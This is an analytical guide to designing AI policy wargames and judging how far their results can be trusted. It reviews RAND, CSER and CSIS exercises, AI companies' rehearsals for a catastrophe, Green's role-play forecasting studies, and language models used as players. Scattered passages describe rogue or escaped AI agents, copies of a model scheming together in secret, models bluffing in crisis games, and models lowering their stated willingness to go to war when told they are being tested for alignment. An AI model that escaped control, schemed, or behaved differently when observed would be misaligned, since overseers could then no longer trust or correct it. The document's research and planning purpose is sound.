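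During the opening briefing, each player answers this question: "Out of 100 futures that begin like this one, in how many does the home government gain the power to block a release by the end of 2029?" Asking for a count out of 100 has helped people avoid probability errors. Players answer again during the silent writing, which gives the team ten separate opinions before the most confident person speaks. CSER also surveys players of Intelligence Rising before and after each game.

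The debrief starts by revealing the sealed card and the secret actions, because players cannot explain their mistakes until they know what was hidden from them. Avin and colleagues then ask which developments seemed surprising, and record any disagreement with how players chose actions or how the facilitator resolved them. They value this stage because it challenges the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. The agency spends its last 15 minutes on a question from RAND's format: what could somebody have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage?

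Two note-takers share the room, one following the governments and the other following everyone else. For each decision they record

- who decided, when, and which options they considered
- the reason they gave, in their own words if possible
- what they believed at that moment, even if it was false
- what they said would have changed their mind
- how the facilitator resolved the action, with the percentages, the roll and any objection.

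RAND's note-takers also listen for unstated needs. Players who argue for ten minutes about who launched an attack, for example, need a faster way to trace attacks. The note-takers should record the argument separately from what they infer from it, so that others can draw different conclusions. For the 26 games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic disruption (2026), the note-takers used a standard template. An internal AI tool then combined the notes, and RAND reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness.

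### How games go wrong

One player often dominates, perhaps the most senior person present or the one who knows most about AI. The facilitator can ask the most junior player for a plan first, as Moltke did with his officers. Having teams write down their actions also helps, because a quieter member can ask to see the card before the team submits it. If this is not enough, the facilitator can send the dominant player to a long private negotiation and let the others decide without them.

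Facilitators can steer the story without meaning to. They know the scenario and want the game to be interesting, so they may give extra dice to whichever action leads to a crisis. The risk is greatest in free-form games, where the facilitator also plays everyone who isn't in the room. The agency has one person tell the story and another set the odds. It also tells players that they may object to any result and that a note-taker will record the objection, even if the game goes on.

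Some players turn their role into a caricature, such as a rival state that steals everything, a chief executive who thinks only of money, or an AI that plots against humanity from the start. Playing a villain is fun and easier than working out what a real official could get approved. A good role sheet therefore lists the character's constraints: who can dismiss them, what they fear losing, and what they have already promised. The facilitator can also ask the player for the best objection a colleague of the character would raise. In their early games, Avin and colleagues sometimes met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to discuss the role.

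Players can also be too cautious. If they do only what is most likely, they will produce no surprises. Avin and colleagues suggest that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real actor has only a 10 per cent chance of doing.

Time limits can distort how a game ends. Players who know it is the last turn may launch an attack or sign a treaty because they won't have to live with the consequences. Facilitators who are short of time may also resolve a crisis in two sentences, with an outcome no player chose. The agency doesn't tell its players how many turns there will be. If the fourth turn is unfinished at 3:10, the facilitator stops it there, and the notes describe the game as unfinished. The players then write about the next six months, which is more useful than an invented ending.

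Games also tend to run late. The AI Futures Project schedules four hours for its exercise, but the player who complained about quick decisions remembered more than six. When a game runs late, the debrief usually gets cut short, even though that is when players explain why they acted as they did. The agency sets a fixed start time for the debrief and drops the fourth turn if the third ends after 2:50.

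A trial run reveals most timing problems. Sentient Futures' *AGIxAnimals Wargame* adapted the AI Futures exercise to questions about animal welfare, with four turns in three hours. The organisers first ran the original exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then tried a new scenario at another event, and made further changes before the game they cared about. The agency's single trial with its own staff took an afternoon and showed that the game needed someone to play the legislature.

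## What games about AI have shown so far

Before the real game, the agency's team looks at what players did in earlier games about AI. It wants to know which results keep coming up and which of them the designers had more or less written into the rules.

### Races and fragile agreements

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games of Intelligence Rising from 2020 to 2024. An expert in structured elicitation, which uses set questions to draw out people's judgements, asked the game's three senior facilitators what decision makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept returning, and how the games had changed the facilitators' own views.

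The facilitators remembered similar events from many games. Teams raced towards advanced AI, which made the world less stable. They spied on one another, so cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Companies formed national blocs with their home governments. Teams also made fragile international agreements. Policy lagged behind the technology, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of AI development.

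The rules push players towards several of these results. Governments and companies compete, a team can win by safely developing transformative AI, and cyber power is one of the resources it can use, so a race with some espionage is the obvious way to play. A team gets only two actions for every two years of the story, which makes slow policy likely. The agreements are more informative, though the rules also encourage teams to sign them and to cheat, because everyone loses if global stability falls to zero but a team can still win alone.

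The records are also incomplete. Only 17 of the 43 games had documentation forms, so for the other 26 the study depends on what three people remembered. Dramatic events, such as a treaty collapsing in the last half hour, are easier to remember than a treaty holding. The same three people also designed the game and helped write the paper. Having an outsider ask the questions makes it harder for them to steer the discussion, but it cannot recover details that nobody wrote down.

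The agency wants to know whether fast progress leads to a race or an agreement. In Intelligence Rising, players race and also reach agreements. To learn more, the team would need to know what was happening when the talks began, who proposed them, and what broke the agreement. A list of themes leaves out these details, which is a good reason for the agency to have its own two note-takers.

RAND's "Day After" games show the same rivalry from only one side because all the players advise the same government. In *Cyber Surprise*, American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. American spies start to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks as the flaws disappear. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications, and Taiwan's networks suffer crippling disruption just before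 a major typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but does not prove it.

RAND ran this scenario six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior security officials. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of the results, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access before it vanished, and several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". Others suggested stealing the model.

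That reasoning is easy to follow, but the designers supplied its main premise by making American access disappear at the start. China also had no team of its own to retaliate or offer a deal. The games show that well-informed people can quickly find the case for striking first persuasive. They are much weaker evidence that a government would strike first, since a real president would hear from people who would have to live with the retaliation.

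The economic games produced a milder version of the same dilemma, and players found no easy way out of it. They told RAND that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could cause the United States to lose economic and political ground.

When somebody does play the other side, the outcome can depend on who that person is. Thomas Kwa contrasts a session of the AI Futures exercise in which the United States was cautious and capable with one in which China was. Two sessions are too few to show which is more likely, but they suggest that a government's restraint in a game may come from the person playing it. An agency that can run two games should therefore have its players swap sides for the second.

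*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which an AI agent played China. A bipartisan group from two committees of the House of Representatives played the United States. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent can play the same way in every game, which a human volunteer cannot. But because it learned from past operations, it may be least reliable on how China would behave once AI has changed what is possible.

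RAND's Tsunami also concerns relations between states, but the leaders in the game face more than a single attack. They have to bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in most fields, into their own societies amid economic, military and cultural challenges. RAND learned from developing the game as well as from playing it, much as the agency did when its trial run revealed the missing legislature.

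### Not knowing who attacked

Players of Robot Insurgency, RAND's scenario about a cyberattack in Los Angeles, spent much of the first turn arguing about who was responsible. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months starting in spring 2025, and players had this argument every time. They had good reason to, because each suspect called for a different response.

- If China did it, players considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also stop China from moving in the Taiwan Strait.
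- If terrorists did it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI did it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI spread.

A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so the players looked for actions that would be right whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also said that not knowing whether another attack was coming would push them towards more aggressive measures.

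RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026 by former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China stirs up existing anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart quickly enough to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the trouble first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

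Uncertainty about the attacker thus appears in three scenarios, including *Cyber Surprise*, because RAND's designers put it there. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players had to decide, among other things, how to respond without knowing who the attacker was. The players themselves noticed that the responses conflict and looked for some that don't.

The same caution applies to shutting systems down. Players in all four Robot Insurgency games wanted to switch off infected machines, but the scenario already had the government considering a shutdown. The players themselves added a list of practical obstacles. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many of the robots might be imports, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. Some players thought an off switch would have to be physical, because an attacker could disable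 a software one.

Societal Warfare contains an even clearer case. Players concluded that hostile messages work because the audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. This may well be true, but the scenario they were given already had China exploiting existing grievances.

### Counting results

A tally of how games ended would be more useful than a list of themes, but the "Day After" format cannot produce one because the players' advice doesn't change the prepared second turn. Smith and colleagues do sometimes count how many groups raised a subject. Players in all four games discussed who was responsible, whether more attacks would follow and how to shut machines down. Players in two games discussed the public's reaction, including the possibility that people would take matters into their own hands.

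Four games are too few to tell how common a subject is. Even a subject that only 70 per cent of such groups would raise has about a one in four chance of coming up in all four games. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends and judge which policies work best once they have enough runs of a single scenario.

Who played also matters, because this group would probably recognise a rogue AI sooner than a real cabinet would. The four games had 50 players, 33 of them analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND looked for officials first in offices that dealt with AI policy, then widened the search to other security agencies and to people who had shown an interest in AI.

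RAND's reports also overlap, which makes it hard to count the games. One report combines 26 games that used five scenarios: *Cyber Surprise*, one called Remote Control, one about business and civil society, and two about energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. Another combines 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. Reports on single scenarios include *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), about an AI-generated virus whose accidental release causes a pandemic, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).

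| Subject of the report | Games | When they took place |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | By October 2025 |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 |
| Viral Uplift (119 players) | 10 | By April 2026 |
| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025–May 2026 |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025–April 2026 |
| Five scenarios together | 26 | June 2025–February 2026 |
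| Europe | 17 | October 2025–February 2026 |

The column adds up to 102, but that total is unreliable because some games may be counted twice. The 26 economic games also include the Business and Civil Society scenario, so a game of it in November 2025 could appear in two reports. A European Energy game that December could be in both the five-scenario report and the European one, and a *Cyber Surprise* session from the autumn could also be counted twice. A finding that appears in two of these reports may therefore come from a single game.

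Even 102 games would be only part of the total, since RAND now refers on its website to hundreds of simulations. Girven describes the games as a way to bring structured feedback to a policy field that is still largely speculative. Regular reports help with that, but finding out how often something happened requires a single list that includes every game once.

### Governments that depend on developers

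The most relevant finding for the agency is that players repeatedly lacked information about the AI systems. In *Robot Insurgency*, they wanted the government to be able to examine an unfamiliar model quickly. They were unsure how to arrange this, since most people with the skills work for AI companies, and they thought the government might need to partner with those companies. In *Cyber Surprise*, players didn't know how advanced China's system was and lacked reliable information about comparable American models.

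Players in the economic games included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. They repeatedly worried that a few companies in control of transformative AI could resist oversight and capture the political process. RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate the most advanced systems independently, so they don't have to rely on developers' own reports. After the Societal Warfare games, it also recommended that the government learn more about how companies develop AI.

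European officials had similar difficulties. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials relied on what developers chose to disclose, and their negotiations were slow.

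All this supports the case for an audit unit, and it comes from people who had no stake in the agency's proposal, but it relies on a single method. RAND looks for the capabilities players wished they had, so its games will nearly always produce a list of things that governments lack. Players can list a capability without giving anything up, whereas the agency's director has to pay for 200 staff and give up something else. The players also didn't find out whether a developer would give auditors access once a government had hired them. The director can conclude from these games that the information would be valuable in a crisis, but whether the unit could get it remains a question for the agency's own game.

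Players in nearly every economic game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. They also pointed out that income tax would bring in less just as people needed more public spending. Both findings follow quite directly from the starting assumption that AGI replaces workers on a large scale, so neither is evidence that it will.

RAND's proposed remedy is more useful to a planner. RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to start when job losses pass a set threshold. This shortens the delays in noticing a change and in acting on it.

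### When the AI itself is a player

In Robot Insurgency, nobody plays the rogue AI and it doesn't communicate, so players had to guess its goals. They asked for research into the motives and psychology of such a system. In the AI Futures exercise, a person plays the rogue AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has described doing so for an afternoon in one session. Having a human play the AI lets the other players bargain with it and be deceived by it, but its behavior then depends on how one person imagines an AI would act.

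*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game that ended with a rogue superintelligence on the loose. The players largely agreed afterwards that it would probably outmanoeuvre everybody else. They thought it might use hacking, social engineering or a method they would never think of.

This was a judgement about what would have happened next, which the group did not play out. Players also cannot argue against the last possibility inside a game, because if an AI may succeed by means that nobody can imagine, no defence they propose will count against it. A facilitator who accepts that argument has decided how the game ends, but demanding a specific plan rules out the possibility the players feared.

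The same author distinguishes a single rogue system from a coordinated failure, in which all the copies of a model turn on people at the same time after scheming secretly for a long time. These dangers are easy to confuse, and the agency's game contains both. Its inject is one escaped agent, while the sealed card determines whether AI systems in general share their developers' aims. The note-takers should record which danger the players think they are facing, because stopping one agent would not stop the other copies.

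### Rehearsals by AI companies

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished on 9 October as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It could begin with a swarm of agents escaping from a company's test environment, or with somebody misusing a model already available.

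The companies focus on rehearsing the political aftermath. They expect a public revolt against the technology and its leaders, and their planning concentrates on educating members of Congress. They know regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Their planners assumed the Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move fast to shut down AI. They also expected obstacles: a Congress with too little expertise, an economy that depends on building AI infrastructure, and models that anyone can already download.

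OpenAI confirmed it holds preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* both rely on Axios for the story, so they don't confirm it. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. This is a forecast, not a finding from the exercises, and anyone can check it in October 2027.

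The US Army has had executives from 14 technology companies play alongside its own cyber specialists. Breaking Defense (2026) reports on the Army's second AI tabletop exercise, held in May and set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has become a cyber war. The enemy uses AI to launch repeated attacks that adapt to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people can follow. Afterwards Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked whether people should be less closely involved in decisions during a conflict than in peacetime. This is a fair question, but it was bound to come up after a scenario in which people are too slow.

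The agency learns from the companies' plans that its response rules left out lobbying by developers. Under those rules, the leading developer notices an incident, decides whether to pause, and then waits to see what its government will do. A real developer may arrive the next morning with a draft law. The team adds a line to the chief executive's role sheet saying that the company has already prepared its proposals and knows which legislators it will call first.

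### Which results come from the players

The team sorts the main patterns by where they appeared and by what the design contributed.

| Pattern | Games that report it | What the design contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China compete | Intelligence Rising, *Cyber Surprise*, economic games | Rival teams, or a rival power in the briefing |
| States make agreements that prove fragile | Intelligence Rising | Reasons to sign and reasons to cheat |
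| Nobody is sure who attacked | Robot Insurgency, *Cyber Surprise*, Societal Warfare | A hidden or ambiguous attacker |
| Governments know too little about AI systems | Robot Insurgency, *Cyber Surprise*, economic games, European exercises | A search for missing capabilities |
| Policy is too slow | Intelligence Rising, economic games, Societal Warfare | Few actions per turn, or a crisis that worsens on schedule |
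| Income tax brings in less | Economic games | AGI that displaces workers |

Competition and slow policy appear in more kinds of game than any other pattern. Most people who think about AI, including the games' designers, would have predicted both before playing, so the agreement between games partly reflects what their designers already believed.

A pattern that only one group reports is not necessarily weaker, because a game's design affects what it can show. Only Intelligence Rising produced fragile treaties, but RAND's "Day After" games have a single team and so can't produce treaties between teams. Their absence from RAND's results is therefore not evidence against the finding. Players in the economic games discussed taxes at length because their scenarios raised the subject. Sentient Futures adapted the AI Futures exercise to focus on animals, and players of that version will come away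 with concerns that a cyberattack scenario would not have prompted.

The agency's team uses the table to write down its expectations before the players arrive. It expects a race, an argument about who shut down the payment systems, and complaints that the government knows too little about the models. The team's game design pushes players towards all three, so the team will learn little if they happen. It would learn more if the leading developer voluntarily let the auditors in after the first incident, because the developer's private goal is to release first, and an audit gets in the way of that.

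## How far a game's outcome can be trusted

Suppose the leading developer in the agency's game lets the auditors in after the first incident. The team could draw several conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that a real developer might do the same, that most developers would, that the audit unit was the reason, or that the players now understand developers better.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
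|---|---|---|
| An outcome is possible | A developer could open its models after an incident | One game, and a check that a real developer could take every step |
| An outcome is likely | Most developers would | Many independent games, and proof that similar games have matched real events |
| A policy causes it | Developers open up because the audit unit exists | Games with and without the unit, with groups assigned at random |
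| Players learned something | The director now predicts developers' decisions better | A test before and after, and a similar group that did not play |

Even the first claim can be wrong. The developer's home government might forbid it by law to show its models to foreigners, and if nobody in the room knows this, the facilitator may allow something that could not happen. The agency therefore asks a lawyer and a former employee of a developer to check the note-takers' record.

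### Green's experiments with real disputes

The most direct evidence that role-play can show what is likely comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. His paper *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a real dispute had decided. Some people, mostly students, used their own judgement. Others were experts in game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others choose. A third group, again mostly students, acted out the dispute. Everybody worked from the same description and chose from the same short list of possible decisions.

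In one dispute, nurses went on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. Five people played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, usually for 45 minutes to an hour. They then marked the decision they had reached, or the one they would have expected to reach with more time. Each group's answer counted as one forecast.

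Across six disputes, 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts, and 64 per cent were right. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts, and 37 per cent were right. People using their own judgement made 207, and 28 per cent were right. Picking at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. He dropped one of the original six, about a drug company's board, because nobody had played the other side. That dispute was also the only one in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players. These are the percentages of correct forecasts for the remaining eight disputes.

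| Dispute | Random choice | Own judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steelmaker's new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
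| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight cases. If it were no better than asking game theorists, the chance of it beating them every time would be 1 in 256. Few people expect this result. When Green and Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners beforehand, the typical guess was that game theorists would be right 50 per cent of the time and role-play 40 per cent.

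Taking the most common result of several role-plays worked better still, and gave the right decision in seven of the eight disputes. In the Dutch artists' dispute, the most common result was only similar to the real decision. Running more role-plays of that dispute would probably have made the wrong answer look more certain.

### Objections to the experiments

Armstrong (2002) defended the research in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, but he had collected much of the role-play data himself, so he was not an independent judge. Reviewers had complained about the small number of experts and disputes, the lack of rewards for accuracy, and experimenters who expected role-play to win. Armstrong replied that the design if anything favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names. His argument is reasonable, but only 21 of the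 558 game theorists Green approached gave forecasts, and the others might have done better or worse. Armstrong wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the study, and Green called for the same in *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to his critics.

According to a blog post, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), another critic, Bolton, argued that role-play depends on game theory because whoever designs the roles has to analyse the conflict first. The game theorists also seem not to have built any formal models, so the experiments tested their judgement more than game theory. Neither point changes the practical advice much, since a manager who hires a game theorist will get that person's judgement.

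The lists of possible decisions are a more serious problem. Green says that for six of the eight disputes, the researchers compiled the list after the dispute was over. Someone who knows how a dispute ended is unlikely to leave the real outcome off the list, and may describe the situation in a way that makes that outcome easier to reach. Nobody can draw up a list with that knowledge for a dispute about AI in 2029.

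### From past disputes to AI

These disputes had a few parties with familiar jobs, who were already in conflict and had to make one decision soon. The agency's negotiation with a developer over access to models is quite similar. Whether fast progress leads to a race or an agreement is a very different question, because it depends on years of decisions, on technology that does not exist yet, and perhaps on what AI systems do. Green's results therefore give the agency some reason to trust its players on how the access negotiation will turn out, but almost no reason to trust them on whether there will be a race.

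Forecasters often turn to past cases when they have no better guide. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, people who compared each dispute with similar ones in a structured way were right 45 per cent of the time. There are no past cases of a government deciding how to treat AI systems that do most AI research, though there are many of companies deciding whether to admit inspectors.

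The agency can test its method on disputes that are still open. For example, several groups could play out whether the Australian government will require AI developers to report incidents, and the agency could seal the results until the government decides. One correct prediction would prove little, but someone guessing at random among four possible decisions in each of five disputes would get at least four right less than 2 per cent of the time.

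When the team reports such results, it should include the less common outcomes. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a publisher and an association of forecasters. People using their own judgement gave a 12 per cent chance that the contract would end. In the role-plays it ended 42 per cent of the time, so the most common result was still an agreement. In the real negotiation, the parties cancelled the contract, though both stood to lose substantially by doing so.

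### How much repetition can rule out

If an outcome happens in a share *p* of all games, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with never having seen the outcome, at 95 per cent confidence, the team sets this chance to 5 per cent and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

| Independent games without the outcome | Highest rate still consistent with them |
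|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If no developer admits the auditors in ten games, developers might still admit them in a quarter of all such games. By the same formula, an outcome that occurs in four out of four games could have a true rate as low as 47 per cent.

Games are seldom independent, though. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising shared a set of rules and a small group of facilitators. Suppose three facilitators had each run about 14 of them, and that the correlation between two games with the same facilitator was 0.2. A standard correction divides the number of games by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other games each facilitator ran:

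43 ÷ (1 + 13.3 × 0.2) ≈ 12.

The 43 games would then count as about 12 independent ones, and the highest rate consistent with never seeing an outcome would rise from 6.7 per cent to more than 20 per cent. The estimate also depends on the outcome having been absent from every game, which is hard to establish for the many that left no written record.

No correction can deal with an assumption that all the games share. If the rules never let a developer open its models, no developer will do so in a thousand games. The team can then be confident that this happens in fewer than 0.3 per cent of games played by those rules, but it will have learned nothing about how likely real developers are to open their models.

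### Who plays, for what stakes, and what they think the organisers want

People who volunteer for a game about AI tend to work on it or worry about it already. This matters more in a game, where the result is the players' own behaviour, than in a survey of experts. Armstrong points out that the most interested experts are the best ones to ask for a forecast, because they are judging how others will behave. If an agency recruits from AI safety groups, the players acting as heads of government may take auditors' warnings unusually seriously. The agency should also invite some people who have never thought about the subject, since most real ministers haven't.

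Players also risk nothing, so someone playing a head of government can start a conflict without living with the consequences. Armstrong cites a review of ten studies that found little evidence that money makes people's forecasts more accurate, but a bigger prize would still not make players fear losing an election or a war. Green's role-players had almost nothing at stake either, yet recklessness was not their worst failing. They made their best predictions about the dispute between Iraq and Syria, the only one of his disputes that threatened to become a war. That is reassuring, but it is one case, and the real governments in it avoided war.

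Players may also try to guess what the organisers want. Armstrong cites a 1970 study in which participants cared less about helping the experimenters than about looking good. In a game run by an audit agency, welcoming auditors may make a player look good. The agency therefore describes the game in its invitation as one about relations between governments and developers, and the facilitator does not tell players which result would surprise the team.

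The facilitator's beliefs can also decide the outcome, as the dice in the trial run showed. After the game, the agency gives the players' written actions to a second facilitator, who resolves them without knowing what the first one decided. If the two disagree about whether an escaped agent could have been stopped, the team reports both versions and does not attribute the result to the players.

### Testing whether a policy made the difference

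If developers in a game admit auditors after a second incident, the incident may have caused the decision, or the players may have been about to admit them anyway. To find out which, the agency would have to run the same game with and without the second incident and randomly assign groups to the two versions.

This takes many games. Suppose strict rules follow in 30 per cent of games without a second incident and in 60 per cent of games with one. The agency would need about 42 games of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With ten players a game, that is 840 people, and the agency has invited ten. It could instead give each of 84 people one of two written versions of the crisis and ask for a single decision. This is far cheaper, but it doesn't show how the parties respond to one another, which is what the agency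 wanted to learn from a game.

Language models make such experiments affordable. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two or three models choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as one attacks. In one of the conditions tested, 65 per cent of games ended in conflict. Wars often started early, so the models were not gradually learning to distrust one another.

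Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used an even simpler set-up to measure the effect of a cue from the organisers. He asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. The models read forecasts that gave a low or high value for each of five factors: the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then ten more times with an opening sentence saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This produced 12,800 ratings.

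The added sentence lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness to go to war fell in all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 with it. This change was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and support at home, as the weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

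Because the two versions were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the sentence caused the change. It doesn't show that people would react as strongly, and the models made isolated decisions without an opponent. But if an organiser opens a game with a speech about responsible leadership, some of the restraint that follows may come from the speech.

### Whether players learn anything

Published before-and-after results for games about AI are hard to find, although the Cambridge centre behind Intelligence Rising surveys its players before and after they play. Organisers more often report what players thought of the game afterwards. In April 2025, the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies, organised a geopolitical game that six people played with AI assistants. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI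 System*, report an average rating of 4.25 out of 5. Three-quarters of those who answered said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered.

Three-quarters of six people is four and a half, so not all six can have answered the survey. The figures fit four replies. Even with complete answers, the survey could not have shown whether the players had become better at anything. Everyone who answered agreed that their assistant seemed accurate, but they might have thought so even if it wasn't.

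The agency already asks its players before and after the game how often the home government would gain the power to block a release. A change in their answers shows that the game influenced them, though their new answers may be less accurate. To test for learning, the agency needs questions with known answers, such as how long it took a government to hear about a particular AI incident, or tasks such as spotting the delay in a new response plan. If there are more volunteers than places, the agency can draw lots for the first game and give the same test to those still waiting to play. Without this comparison group, the agency could mistake the effect of a month's news for the effect of the game.

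### Language models as players and umpires

Snow Globe, the software used in the April 2025 game, can also run games without people. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) explains that it handles games in which players may do anything they can describe. A language model plays each character from a short description of the character's outlook. Each turn, the software sends every player the story so far and asks for their plan. A model acting as umpire then combines the plans into an account of what happens next. Adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" to the umpire's instructions is enough to produce events that nobody planned, such as riots. A person can take over any role, including the umpire's.

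The umpire's most common faults were repeating itself from turn to turn and inventing plans that players had not made. Invented plans would ruin a research game, because the notes would record decisions that players never made. A team that uses a model as umpire should check every result against the players' written actions.

Hogan and Brennen tried the software on two invented countries that wanted the same province, running each combination of peaceful and hawkish leaders 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once with two peaceful leaders, four times with one hawk and 14 times with two hawks. They warn against taking the raw probabilities seriously. Twenty runs also leave a wide margin of error, since 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. The hawks' instructions told them to pursue their goals even if it meant starting a war, so the test mainly confirms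 that the models followed instructions. Models do not always do so. Brennan and colleagues found that a small model often leaned towards negotiation whatever character it had to play, while a larger one did so less.

Those models are now out of date, but a more recent comparison also gives reason for caution. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of business students in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models therefore matched the students' choices hardly more often than random picks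 would.

This disagreement makes the models poor substitutes for the students once events start to build on one another. It does not mean the models are bad strategists, because the students were not experts and two groups of students might also have disagreed with each other. Agreement was highest in a simulation of a wildfire, where the parties mostly had to cooperate, and lowest in one about rivalry in the Arctic, which is closer to the agency's game.

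The models' explanations in the students' simulations stressed stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. In the nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models from about the same time bluffed. In one turn, a model signalled a move rated 175 on an escalation scale but made one rated 850. The models were often good at predicting one another, but could be catastrophically wrong when it mattered most. The contrast between the two sets of games suggests that a model's apparent character depends heavily on the game it is playing.

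A fair test would have people and models play the same game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which models bargain over Greenland, acknowledges that it made no such comparison and that the research team designed the actions, framing and payoffs. It recommends having policy students or experts play the game next.

Models look more useful for widening a list of possibilities. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and human participants in a Futures Wheel, an exercise in which people start from a new development and keep asking what would happen next. The four developments included a chatbot that imitates a dead person. In 30 runs for each development, the simulated participants produced 103 distinct risks to society as a whole. The 42 experts and 42 laypeople named fewer and narrower risks, but other experts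 judged the human experts' risks to be more likely.

The difference in breadth arises partly because the researchers filtered the models' output to keep the society-wide risks. The likelihood ratings are also opinions, since nobody yet knows which risks will occur. Still, Fröhling and colleagues sensibly propose that models should suggest many consequences and people who know the field should decide which to take seriously.

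### Many cheap games with the same bias

Speed is the main attraction of simulated games. Hogan and Brennen ran a short exercise about an AI incident in under a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more. An agency could run a thousand games overnight for less than one afternoon with ten officials would cost.

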